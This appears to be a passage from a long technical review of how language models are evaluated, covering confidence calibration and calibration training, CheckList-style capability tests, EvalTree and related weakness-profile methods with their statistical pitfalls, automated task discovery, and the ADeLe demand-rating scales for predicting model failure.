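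Right-or-wrong grading rewards models for guessing, but not for stating high confidence in their guesses. A model that answered and added "I'm only 30% sure" would lose no points. This kind of grading is therefore a better explanation for why models guess instead of abstaining than for why they state 95% confidence in wrong answers.

The evidence that grading shapes models is also indirect. The experiment with four models shows that scoring rules change which model ranks highest, but it doesn't show that developers would build less overconfident models under different rules. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that developers can train models to abstain even while most benchmarks reward guessing. But that benchmark's net score penalises errors, so the developers may have been responding to a better incentive.

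### Does longer reasoning make overconfidence worse?

Hiremath and Hiremath argue that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident through what they call "hypothesis lock-in". A model often commits to an answer in its first few words of reasoning, and each later step builds on what came before. A longer chain can therefore become more coherent without becoming more correct, and that coherence may raise the model's confidence.

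The paper's data don't support its main claim. Llama 3.1 8B was given 47 trick questions with four prompts, from "answer directly" to one that asked for several approaches and a check. Average confidence rose slightly, from about 95% with no reasoning to 98% with the most, but accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, therefore fell by half, from 49 points to 24.5. The paper also reports expected calibration error (ECE) values between 0.015 and 0.104. ECE can't be smaller than overconfidence, so these values are impossible if they describe the same answers. Fewer than half of all responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence.

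*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could guess scientists' confidence in 300 statements from UN climate reports. The scientists had labelled their confidence as low, medium, high or very high. The model overstated it by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% with a limit of 384 tokens of reasoning. For expert judgements of what causes cancer, the figure rose from 15.6% to 35.6%. But the researchers didn't ask how sure the model was of its guesses, so it may have overstated the scientists' confidence while having little confidence in its own answers.

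*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), however, compared six reasoning models with chat models of the same size and family on six question sets, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the chat version. Both got about 72% right, so better accuracy can't explain the difference.

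Yoon and colleagues also stopped the reasoning models partway through and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when they removed the parts where a model considered alternatives or went back over its work. Their comparison of Qwen3 with and without long reasoning should isolate the effect of reasoning within a single model, but it is less reliable because the results with reasoning are identical in every figure to those of a different model, QwQ, which suggests a copying error.

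*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports a similar advantage for reasoning models on LifeEval, the test based on life tables. Their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, although the two groups' average scores were close (54.2% and 52.8%). The prompt asked both groups to reason step by step, so the result compares differently trained models rather than short and long reasoning.

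*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) varied effort directly in newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models estimated figures such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Their ranges contained it only 9 to 44% of the time. Across the models, this rate didn't change significantly between low, medium and high effort. It differed more between models, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the models didn't always answer the same questions at each effort level. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions at low effort because it ran out of tokens.

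These results suggest that the model and the task matter more than the reasoning budget. Training a model to reason at length seems to improve its calibration, but giving the same model more tokens has no consistent effect. Reasoning should help most when it can uncover something relevant, such as a rival answer to a trivia question or the fact that few people die within a year of any given age, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. In Lacombe and colleagues' study, extra reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate labels from 41.7% to 45.0% at best, while web search raised it to 88.3%.

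### Training models to state accurate confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. One method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence c with its answer and gives it the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is q² − (c − q)². It is highest when c equals q, and it then rises with q, so the model gains from being accurate and from stating its accuracy correctly. Without the first z in the formula, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

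*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that the reward can only act on confidence levels the model states during training. Developers usually combine the reward with GRPO, which compares answers to the same question. If all the sampled answers are wrong and all state 95% confidence, each earns about −0.90. None scores above average, so the model learns nothing from these highly confident errors. A model that says "100%" almost every time would give this method few differences in confidence to reward.

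*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found another problem with RLCR, which pushed stated confidence towards the extremes. DCPO, which uses separate training signals for confidence and accuracy, produced a more even spread. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On every question set, the change in confidence was more favourable for right answers than for wrong ones. So with suitable training, reasoning can help a model separate its right answers from its errors.

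Developers can also correct confidence without retraining. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of their questions to measure how far each model's estimates were from the true values, relative to the width of its ranges. They then widened the ranges on the remaining questions accordingly, and in most cases close to 95% of the widened ranges contained the true value. They had to calculate this correction separately for each model, effort level and source of questions.

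There is less evidence that calibration training carries over to new tasks. Xie and colleagues reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, but they trained and tested on the same seven tasks, and they warn that confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia and found it poorly calibrated on mathematics and programming. Developers should therefore measure calibration again on any new set of tasks.

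## How does a list of capabilities become tests that find weak spots?

A tester who starts with a list of capabilities needs test items for each one and a rule for deciding which scores are low enough to report as weak spots. In CheckList, which made this approach well known, people choose the capabilities and write the tests. In newer methods, a language model sorts a benchmark's questions into capabilities or invents new tasks for another model to attempt. These methods can cover thousands of questions, but they compare so many capabilities at once that some will look weak by chance.

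### CheckList's grid

Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList in 2020, when most language programs did one job, such as judging whether a comment was positive or negative. CheckList is a grid with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns. Suggested capabilities include vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, tolerance of typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, logic, and working out who did what to whom. Testers add any others that matter for their task and fill in as many cells as they can.

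The grid has three types of test, shown here with comments about airlines:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. A program should rate "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the result. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a comment about a new route should leave its rating the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a comment should not make its rating more positive.

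Only the minimum functionality test needs an answer key. The other two compare a program's outputs before and after a change, so testers can run them on real comments that nobody has labelled.

Testers can use templates to produce the examples in bulk. Given the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each gap, a computer can generate every combination, so 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 nouns give 1,000 sentences. CheckList uses an early language model, RoBERTa, to suggest words that fit, so testers don't have to think of them all themselves.

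Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. The table shows how often each service failed.

| Type of test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." | 19% | 54% | 29% |
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90% | 100% |
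| Minimum functionality | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| Invariance | Change a place name | 7% | 21% | 15% |
| Invariance | Add a random web address or username | 10% | 13% | 25% |
| Directional expectation | Add a negative phrase | 1% | 35% | 5% |

They also tested BERT after further training on film reviews. It was 91.5% accurate on benchmark sentences containing some form of negation, but it failed 85% of the tests in which the negation came at the end, as in the example about the plane. Most benchmark sentences contain other clues to the right answer, so a model can score well on them without handling negation properly.

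A controlled study measured how much CheckList helps testers. Eighteen people with experience in language processing were split into three groups of six, and each person spent two hours testing a version of BERT that detected duplicate questions. The figures are averages per person.

| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5 | 5.5 |
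| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Participants given the list and templates wrote more than twice as many tests as those without help and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the extra bugs came from having the list alone. Participants without it tested about three capabilities each, while those who had it tested seven or eight. The participants themselves judged which bugs were worth fixing, but another person who rated the same bugs reached nearly identical totals.

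CheckList also helped a team that already tested its model thoroughly. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them and found many bugs it hadn't known about. Some involved negation, for which the team already had its own benchmark.

### Applying the grid to general-purpose models

The three types of test still apply to today's models, though the failure rates from 2019 don't. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies them to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

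A chatbot's output is harder to test than a sentiment rating, because testers have to compare meanings, as they do when measuring sampling agreement. They also have to allow for randomness in the output. If a model changes its answer on 10% of questions after a harmless rewording, but on 6% when the prompt stays the same, the rewording accounts for only about four percentage points.

Invariance tests also can't detect an error that stays the same when the input changes. The version of Llama 3 8B that gave the same wrong answer to every wording of a medical question would pass them all.

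General-purpose models lack a specification, so *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the safety claims that developers publish about their own models as a partial substitute. Its method, LEST, selects the claims that a tester can check by sending prompts, matches them to prompts from existing benchmarks, and determines for each claim whether the model should refuse. It then varies the prompts and traces each failure back to the claim that the failure contradicts. This can reveal false claims, but it doesn't cover weaknesses that the developer never wrote about.

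*AutoTestForge* (2025), which also automates test writing, points out two further limits of CheckList. Good templates are hard to design, and a grid of separate capabilities doesn't easily capture how they interact. A model may handle negation and dates well in separate tests but fail on "The contract did not end before March", which involves both.

### Sorting a benchmark into capabilities

Instead of writing new tests, a tester can look for patterns in a model's results on an existing benchmark. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, call the output of such a search a weakness profile, a set of plain-language descriptions of the capabilities on which a model scores poorly. Their method, EvalTree, builds a tree of capabilities in four steps:

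1. A language model reads each question with its solution and describes the skill needed in a short phrase.
2. A second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups with similar lists. It tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way until further division no longer helps.
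4. Working upwards from the single questions, the language model writes a description of each group that covers all the groups inside it.

The model under test plays no part in these steps, so a tester can build the tree once and use it for many models. Each model's accuracy on every group then shows where it does well or badly. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

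To produce the weakness profile, EvalTree starts at the top of the tree and searches for groups whose accuracy is significantly below a threshold chosen by the tester. It reports such a group only if every subgroup with at least 20 questions is also significantly below the threshold. Suppose a model is weak in algebra overall only because of abstract algebra, not basic arithmetic operations. Reporting "algebra" would be misleading, so EvalTree moves down the tree and reports "abstract algebra" if the evidence is strong enough.

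Earlier methods produce flat lists. In QualEval (Murahari et al., 2024), a language model lists capabilities for a benchmark, 20 in this comparison, and rates how relevant each one is to each question. An algorithm then assigns every question to two capabilities. Skill-Slices (Moayeri et al., 2024) also sorts questions into a single level of skills. For TextDiff, Zeng and colleagues gave a language model 50 questions that the tested model had failed and 50 that it had answered correctly, and asked for 20 weaknesses that could explain the difference.

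### Testing the methods on known weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues simulated a model whose weaknesses they had chosen. They wrote ten weaknesses for MATH, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, and had a language model mark the questions that required each one. The chance that the simulated model got a question right was

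0.7 × 0.2^m

where m is the number of chosen weaknesses that the question involves. The simulated model therefore had a 70% chance on questions that involved none of them, 14% on questions that involved one and 2.8% on questions that involved two.

Each method then used the simulated results to produce a list of ten weaknesses. In the table, precision is the share of the area covered by the listed weaknesses that was truly weak, and recall is the share of the truly weak area that the list covered. F1 combines the two into one score, which is high only when both are high.

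| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval and TextDiff had high recall because they listed broad areas, such as "solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations". Ten areas that broad cover nearly every weakness, but also much that the model does well. EvalTree listed more specific areas, such as Vieta's formulas. It also scored better at most other profile lengths and when the simulated weaknesses were milder.

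This test favours methods that group questions by describable skills, because the simulated weaknesses were describable skills. A real model might instead fail on long questions or unusual notation. GPT-4o mini both wrote EvalTree's labels and decided which questions belonged to each weakness, so any consistent misreading would affect both.

Researchers can test a weakness profile through further training, which doesn't require a list of the model's true weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write new training questions about the weaknesses EvalTree found in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these questions raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics questions. Questions based on EvalTree's profile also helped more than those based on QualEval's or TextDiff's, so the benefit didn't come simply from giving the question writer a more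 specific topic. *CRAFT* (2026) uses a similar tree to choose training data for open-ended tasks. Its tree groups individual grading criteria, and one tree has 20,443 of them across six levels.

### Weak spots that arise by chance

EvalTree uses a binomial test to decide whether a group's accuracy is significantly below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model gets 18 of a group's 40 questions right, which is 45%. The p-value is the probability of getting 18 or fewer right if the model's true accuracy is exactly 60%:

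p = Σᵢ C(40, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(40 − i), for i from 0 to 18

C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 40 questions are answered correctly. The sum is about 0.039, which is below EvalTree's default cut-off of 0.05, so EvalTree would count this accuracy as significantly low.

That is reasonable for a single group, but a tree contains many. If a tree had 50 separate groups of 40 questions, and the true accuracy were exactly 60% on every one, no group would be below the threshold, but each would have a 3.9% chance of appearing to be. The tester should then expect about two false alarms, and would have an 86% chance of at least one. With other group sizes, the chance for each group can be closer to 5%, which would give two or three false alarms. False alarms come mostly from groups near the threshold. If the true accuracy were 70%, each group would have less than a one in a thousand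 chance of a false alarm.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for the number of tests, and they leave it to testers to account for this when choosing the threshold. EvalTree's rule about subgroups prevents some false alarms, but it has no effect on groups whose subgroups all have fewer than 20 questions.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 50 groups, the cut-off becomes 0.001, and a group of 40 counts as weak only if the model gets 13 or fewer right. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5%, but it also misses more real weaknesses. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 45%, the uncorrected test detects the weakness 57% of the time and the corrected test only 8%.

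The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding at all. The tester puts the m p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

where p₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest p-value and q is the share of false findings the tester will accept. That group and all those with smaller p-values count as weak. With 50 groups and a q of 10%, the limit for the kth p-value is 0.002 × k. A p-value of 0.039 would therefore count if it were the 20th smallest, where the limit is 0.040, but not if it were the fifth smallest and no later one met its own limit. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison between models, including those that a researcher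 might prefer not to report.

Statistical corrections can't make up for having too few questions. If a model's true accuracy is 45%, a single test needs about 70 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that it is below a 60% threshold. Testing 50 groups with Bonferroni's correction raises this to about 170 questions per group, or 8,500 in total. Few benchmarks are that large, so testers often have to choose between broad capabilities that they can measure well and narrow ones that they can't.

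Chance also exaggerates the worst scores. If a model's true accuracy were 60% on all 50 groups, the lowest of the 50 scores would typically be about 43%. On new questions from that same group, the model would score about 60%. A tester can guard against this by looking for weak spots in one half of the benchmark and measuring them on the other half.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested this approach in *Measurement Under Selection* by giving Claude Haiku 4.5 documents containing tables of staff, projects and renewal codes and asking it to find particular codes. It failed on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of those that needed a short one. The difference was 67 percentage points in the half of the data used to find patterns and 48 in the other half, so the weakness was real, but the 67-point estimate may have been too high.

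They then shuffled the errors at random among the questions, so any pattern they found had to be false. Using the Benjamini–Hochberg method with a q of 10%, they found at least one pattern in about 5 to 7% of these trials. Requiring the pattern to reappear in the other half, with a difference of at least ten points, cut this to about 1.5%. With their own method, JANUS, which estimates the effect of chance by shuffling the group labels, they found false patterns more often, in 3 to 9% of trials after the same check.

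JANUS found no weak spots on 150 questions from one public benchmark and 115 from another, but these samples were too small to find moderate weaknesses. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to find it 80% of the time. A model may therefore still have weaknesses that matter to its users even if an audit of a hundred or so questions finds none.

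### Do weak spots in current models hold up on new questions?

In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on five newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. They split 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks in half, looked for weak spots in the first half and measured them in the second.

The paper's own method, also called TIDE, uses the models' results to shape the tree. A language model reads the questions and proposes ten ways to divide them, without seeing how any model answered. TIDE then chooses the division that best groups together questions on which each model performs consistently or on which the models differ from one another.

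The table shows how far accuracy on the weak spots fell below the model's overall accuracy on new questions, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Average shortfall on new questions |
|---|---|
| TIDE | 12.9 points |
| EvalTree | 5.9 points |
| QualEval | 1.8 points |
| TextDiff | 1.5 points |

The model scored below its overall accuracy on EvalTree's weak spots in 18 of the 20 cases, so most of these weak spots did not arise from chance alone. Their order was much less reliable, with correlations between their severity in the two halves ranging from −0.87 to 1.00. But a group can be weak in both halves without keeping its exact rank, and the correlation varies a great deal by chance when there are only a few weak spots to rank. The low correlations therefore don't necessarily mean that EvalTree's weak spots fail to carry over to new questions, although Chen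 and colleagues interpret them that way.

TIDE also found large differences between models with similar overall scores. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 85.2%. On questions about anatomical structures, Claude scored 81.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%, but GPT-5.4 led on contract law, 88.9% to 77.8%. These gaps are some of the largest among many groups, so chance has probably widened them. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of questions in each group. If the anatomy group had 21 questions, the models would have answered 17 and 13 correctly, a difference of only four. If it had 105, they would have answered 85 and 65 correctly, which would be much stronger evidence.

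### Having one model invent tests for another

A tree built from a benchmark can contain only the capabilities that the benchmark covers. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". Either can be any model, and the same model can play both parts. The process repeats these steps:

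1. The scientist sees a random selection of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task. It writes a program that contains several examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers.
2. It tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't new in an interesting way.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The system records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a weakness if it fails consistently.

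With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 different tasks at about $0.10 each. GPT-4o failed some surprisingly simple tasks. In one, it had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence about a fox and a dog, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but left "dog" in place.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of Lu and colleagues' tasks to be clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring (F1 of 0.86). When the scoring was wrong, it more often accepted a wrong answer than rejected a right one, so it may have hidden some weaknesses. Agreement was lowest on the hardest tasks, which is a serious limitation for testing stronger models because their remaining weaknesses are more likely to be in tasks that are hard to mark.

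The choice of scientist also affects what the search finds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks instead of 1,330, and many were more abstract or combined several fields. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably generate harder tasks and grade them better.

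Invented tasks are better for suggesting a subject's weaknesses than for measuring how often it would fail in normal use. The scientist adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject and looks for unusual tasks, so an easier or more ordinary set would give a different failure rate. A tester can then measure a suspected weakness with a larger set of new questions.

### Missing capabilities, loose labels and hard questions

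Even after 5,000 rounds, about 20% of the tasks that GPT-4o proposed were new, so its list was far from complete. People also miss capabilities. The participants who tested BERT without CheckList never tried several of the capabilities on CheckList's list, and Microsoft's team thought of some that the list lacked, such as sentiment in hashtags like "#IHateYou". The benchmarks used to make automatic lists have gaps too. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) looks for concepts that a benchmark fails to test, as well as those on which a model does badly.

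A capability's label may also describe its questions poorly. Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this in *COMPREHEND* on 256 requests from real users. For each of EvalTree's labels, they picked two requests at random from the group and had a language model estimate how much of the label's content each request supported. The lower of the two estimates averaged 23%. This is partly because EvalTree asks for a description that covers everything in a group, so a label such as "writing and debugging code" may only partly fit a request.

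Their own method, also called COMPREHEND, repeatedly pairs the two most similar requests and describes only what they have in common. This raised the figure to 42%, with labels that averaged 22 words instead of 6. Asking EvalTree for longer labels lowered it to 18%, because the extra detail often applied to only some of the requests.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether better labels lead to a better diagnosis. A language model read the labels and average scores for 64 requests, wrote a report on the tested model's strengths and weaknesses, and used the report to predict each request's score. For Llama 2 7B, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.36 with EvalTree's labels and 0.45 with COMPREHEND's. For Gemma 7B, it rose only from 0.19 to 0.20. With either method, the reports left most of the variation in scores unexplained.

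Several labels can also describe the same weakness. In the test with tables of staff and projects, Repantis and colleagues confirmed five groups with high error rates, but all five involved long chains of lookups. A developer who counted them as five separate problems would overestimate how much there was to fix.

A low score doesn't always mean that the model lacks the capability named in the label. GPT-4o mini's 49.1% on trigonometric geometry may partly reflect harder questions rather than a particular weakness in trigonometry. Comparing several models on the same questions helps to tell which it is. If all of them do badly, the questions may be hard or have wrong answer keys, but if only one does, the weakness more likely belongs to that model. Testers can also rate every question's difficulty on common scales, or change one feature at a time. The test with the tables varied only the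 number of lookups within the same kind of document, which makes the long chains a convincing explanation for the errors.

An apparent weak spot can also result from how answers are judged. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr 7B and Alpaca 13B, on a group of requests that EvalTree had labelled as ethical and inclusive communication. The researchers read the requests and found that many asked for toxic content. GPT-4 had refused to provide it, and voters had preferred the models that complied.

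## Can a profile of abilities predict failure on new tasks?

A weakness profile made by clustering a benchmark's questions covers only the kinds of question in that benchmark. To predict how a model will do on an unfamiliar task, a tester needs to describe old and new tasks in the same terms. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates every question on the same general scales by how much of each ability it demands. They then find the level of demand at which a model starts to fail. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

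### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe has 18 scales, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website, defines in full.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Thinking (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; judging what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
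| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or websites); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Volume measures a task's length separately from its difficulty. Someone who gets 95% of simple additions right has about a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right, even though ten additions take no more arithmetic skill than one. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

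Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and three example questions for each level. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10 should be able to answer a question at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4.

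The levels don't always follow this rule. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 on the scale for modelling other minds for a puzzle in which Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. Most school-age children can answer correctly that she will look where she left it. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to tie the levels to real success rates. It uses a language model to estimate, from the results of tests that people have taken, the share p of the world's population who would answer a question correctly. The question's level is then −log p. With logarithms to base 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. The result depends on how well the language model extrapolates from the people tested to everyone else.

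Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each one on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question, and then settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than random ratings would produce. Agreement ranged from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression. On a scale with six levels, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of roughly one level, so the ratings can separate easy questions from hard ones but are less reliable for distinguishing level 3 from level 4.

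### From right and wrong answers to an ability

A tester runs a model on these questions and estimates its ability on each scale separately. For natural sciences, say, the tester takes the questions at each level and drops any that demand a higher level of something else. The share of right answers usually falls as the level rises, and the tester fits a curve to it:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (ability − demand)))

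Here, s sets how steeply success falls. The ability is the level of demand at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues calculate it as the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number and can't be negative.

Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. It should get about half of the questions at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Its accuracy on the 3,785 questions used to measure this ability was 62%. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest of them 500 times each, accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because accuracy at each level would be the same. An ability also doesn't depend on which other models are tested.

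Zhou and colleagues give a made-up example of how to use a profile. A model has four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model exceeds the demand on every ability except the second, where it has level 2 and the question demands level 4. The tester should predict failure, and the likely reason is the shortfall in the second ability.

Estimates of a model's abilities can be misleading when those abilities are very uneven. Suppose a question demands level 4 in logic and level 3 in medicine, and a model with excellent logic fails because it knows little medicine. Because logic is the question's highest demand, the failure lowers the model's estimated ability in logic but doesn't affect the estimate for medicine, where the model is actually weak.

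### What the ratings show about benchmarks and models

The demand ratings can reveal flaws in a benchmark even before anyone runs a model on it. One benchmark drawn from a civil service examination is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues found that its questions also make considerable demands on most of the other scales. The questions in several tests of reasoning about time cover too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish between levels of ability.

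The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, later compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what they measure according to the ratings. For nine of them, including the LSAT and SAT questions, the two lists had no scale in common. LSAT questions may still require logic, because in the preprint's terms a benchmark is a poor measure of any ability that all its questions demand at a similar level.

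Differences in how demanding tests are may also explain why some researchers report that language models can reason and others that they can't. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents this as resolving the debate by showing that models can reason, but only up to some level of difficulty.

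In the profiles of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Small models trained on the outputs of a much larger one reason well for their size but have less knowledge. Reasoning models do better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, although the result for modelling other minds comes from only about 300 questions. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model scored little higher than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

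Zhou and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' advantage to chain of thought. But they also asked the other models to reason step by step, and allowed them up to 2,000 tokens per answer, compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models. The advantage may therefore come from the reasoning models' training, their higher token limit, or both.

### Predicting success before the model answers

A tester could predict success from the profile alone by subtracting each demand from the matching ability, converting each difference into a chance of success, and averaging the results. In the made-up case, the four differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2. With s set to 1, they give chances of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their ordinary average is 0.67, which wrongly suggests success. The geometric mean, which gives more weight to the lowest value, is still 0.52. Multiplying the four chances gives 0.07, which fits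 the idea that a model needs every ability a question demands.

Zhou and colleagues tried several averages of this kind on the full set of questions, with unguessability as an extra term. The best had an AUROC of 0.757 and an ECE of 0.106, so the predictions ranked questions fairly well but were often too high or too low.

Their main results come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one for each model to predict the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. It uses the question's 18 demands and its unguessability, but not the model's ability profile. They compared it with two predictors that work from the question's text. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, lists of numbers representing the meanings of words, averaged over the question. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, trained further to predict the tested model's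 success.

The table shows AUROC, with ECE in brackets, averaged over the 15 models and weighted toward the more accurate ones. To test predictions on new tasks and new benchmarks, the researchers left every question from a given task or benchmark out of the training data.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
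| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the trained Llama model at ranking questions, but they were much better calibrated. They had a clear advantage on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, training a predictor on the ratings takes about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama model.

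These figures come from the preprint. The ADeLe Team's account, written after the *Nature* publication, gives AUROC values for each model on familiar and new tasks, all within 0.006 of the preprint's. Microsoft says in its summary that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That number probably refers to AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are right.

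Like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), the predictor estimates the probability that a model will answer correctly before the model answers. But unlike P(IK), it doesn't need the model's hidden states, only the question and a record of the model's earlier successes and failures. It is also well calibrated, especially on familiar tasks. A company could use it to send questions the model would probably get wrong to a stronger model or a person, without first paying for the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with the models' own confidence on the same questions, so their results don't show which would find more errors.

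### How much of this is about single questions?

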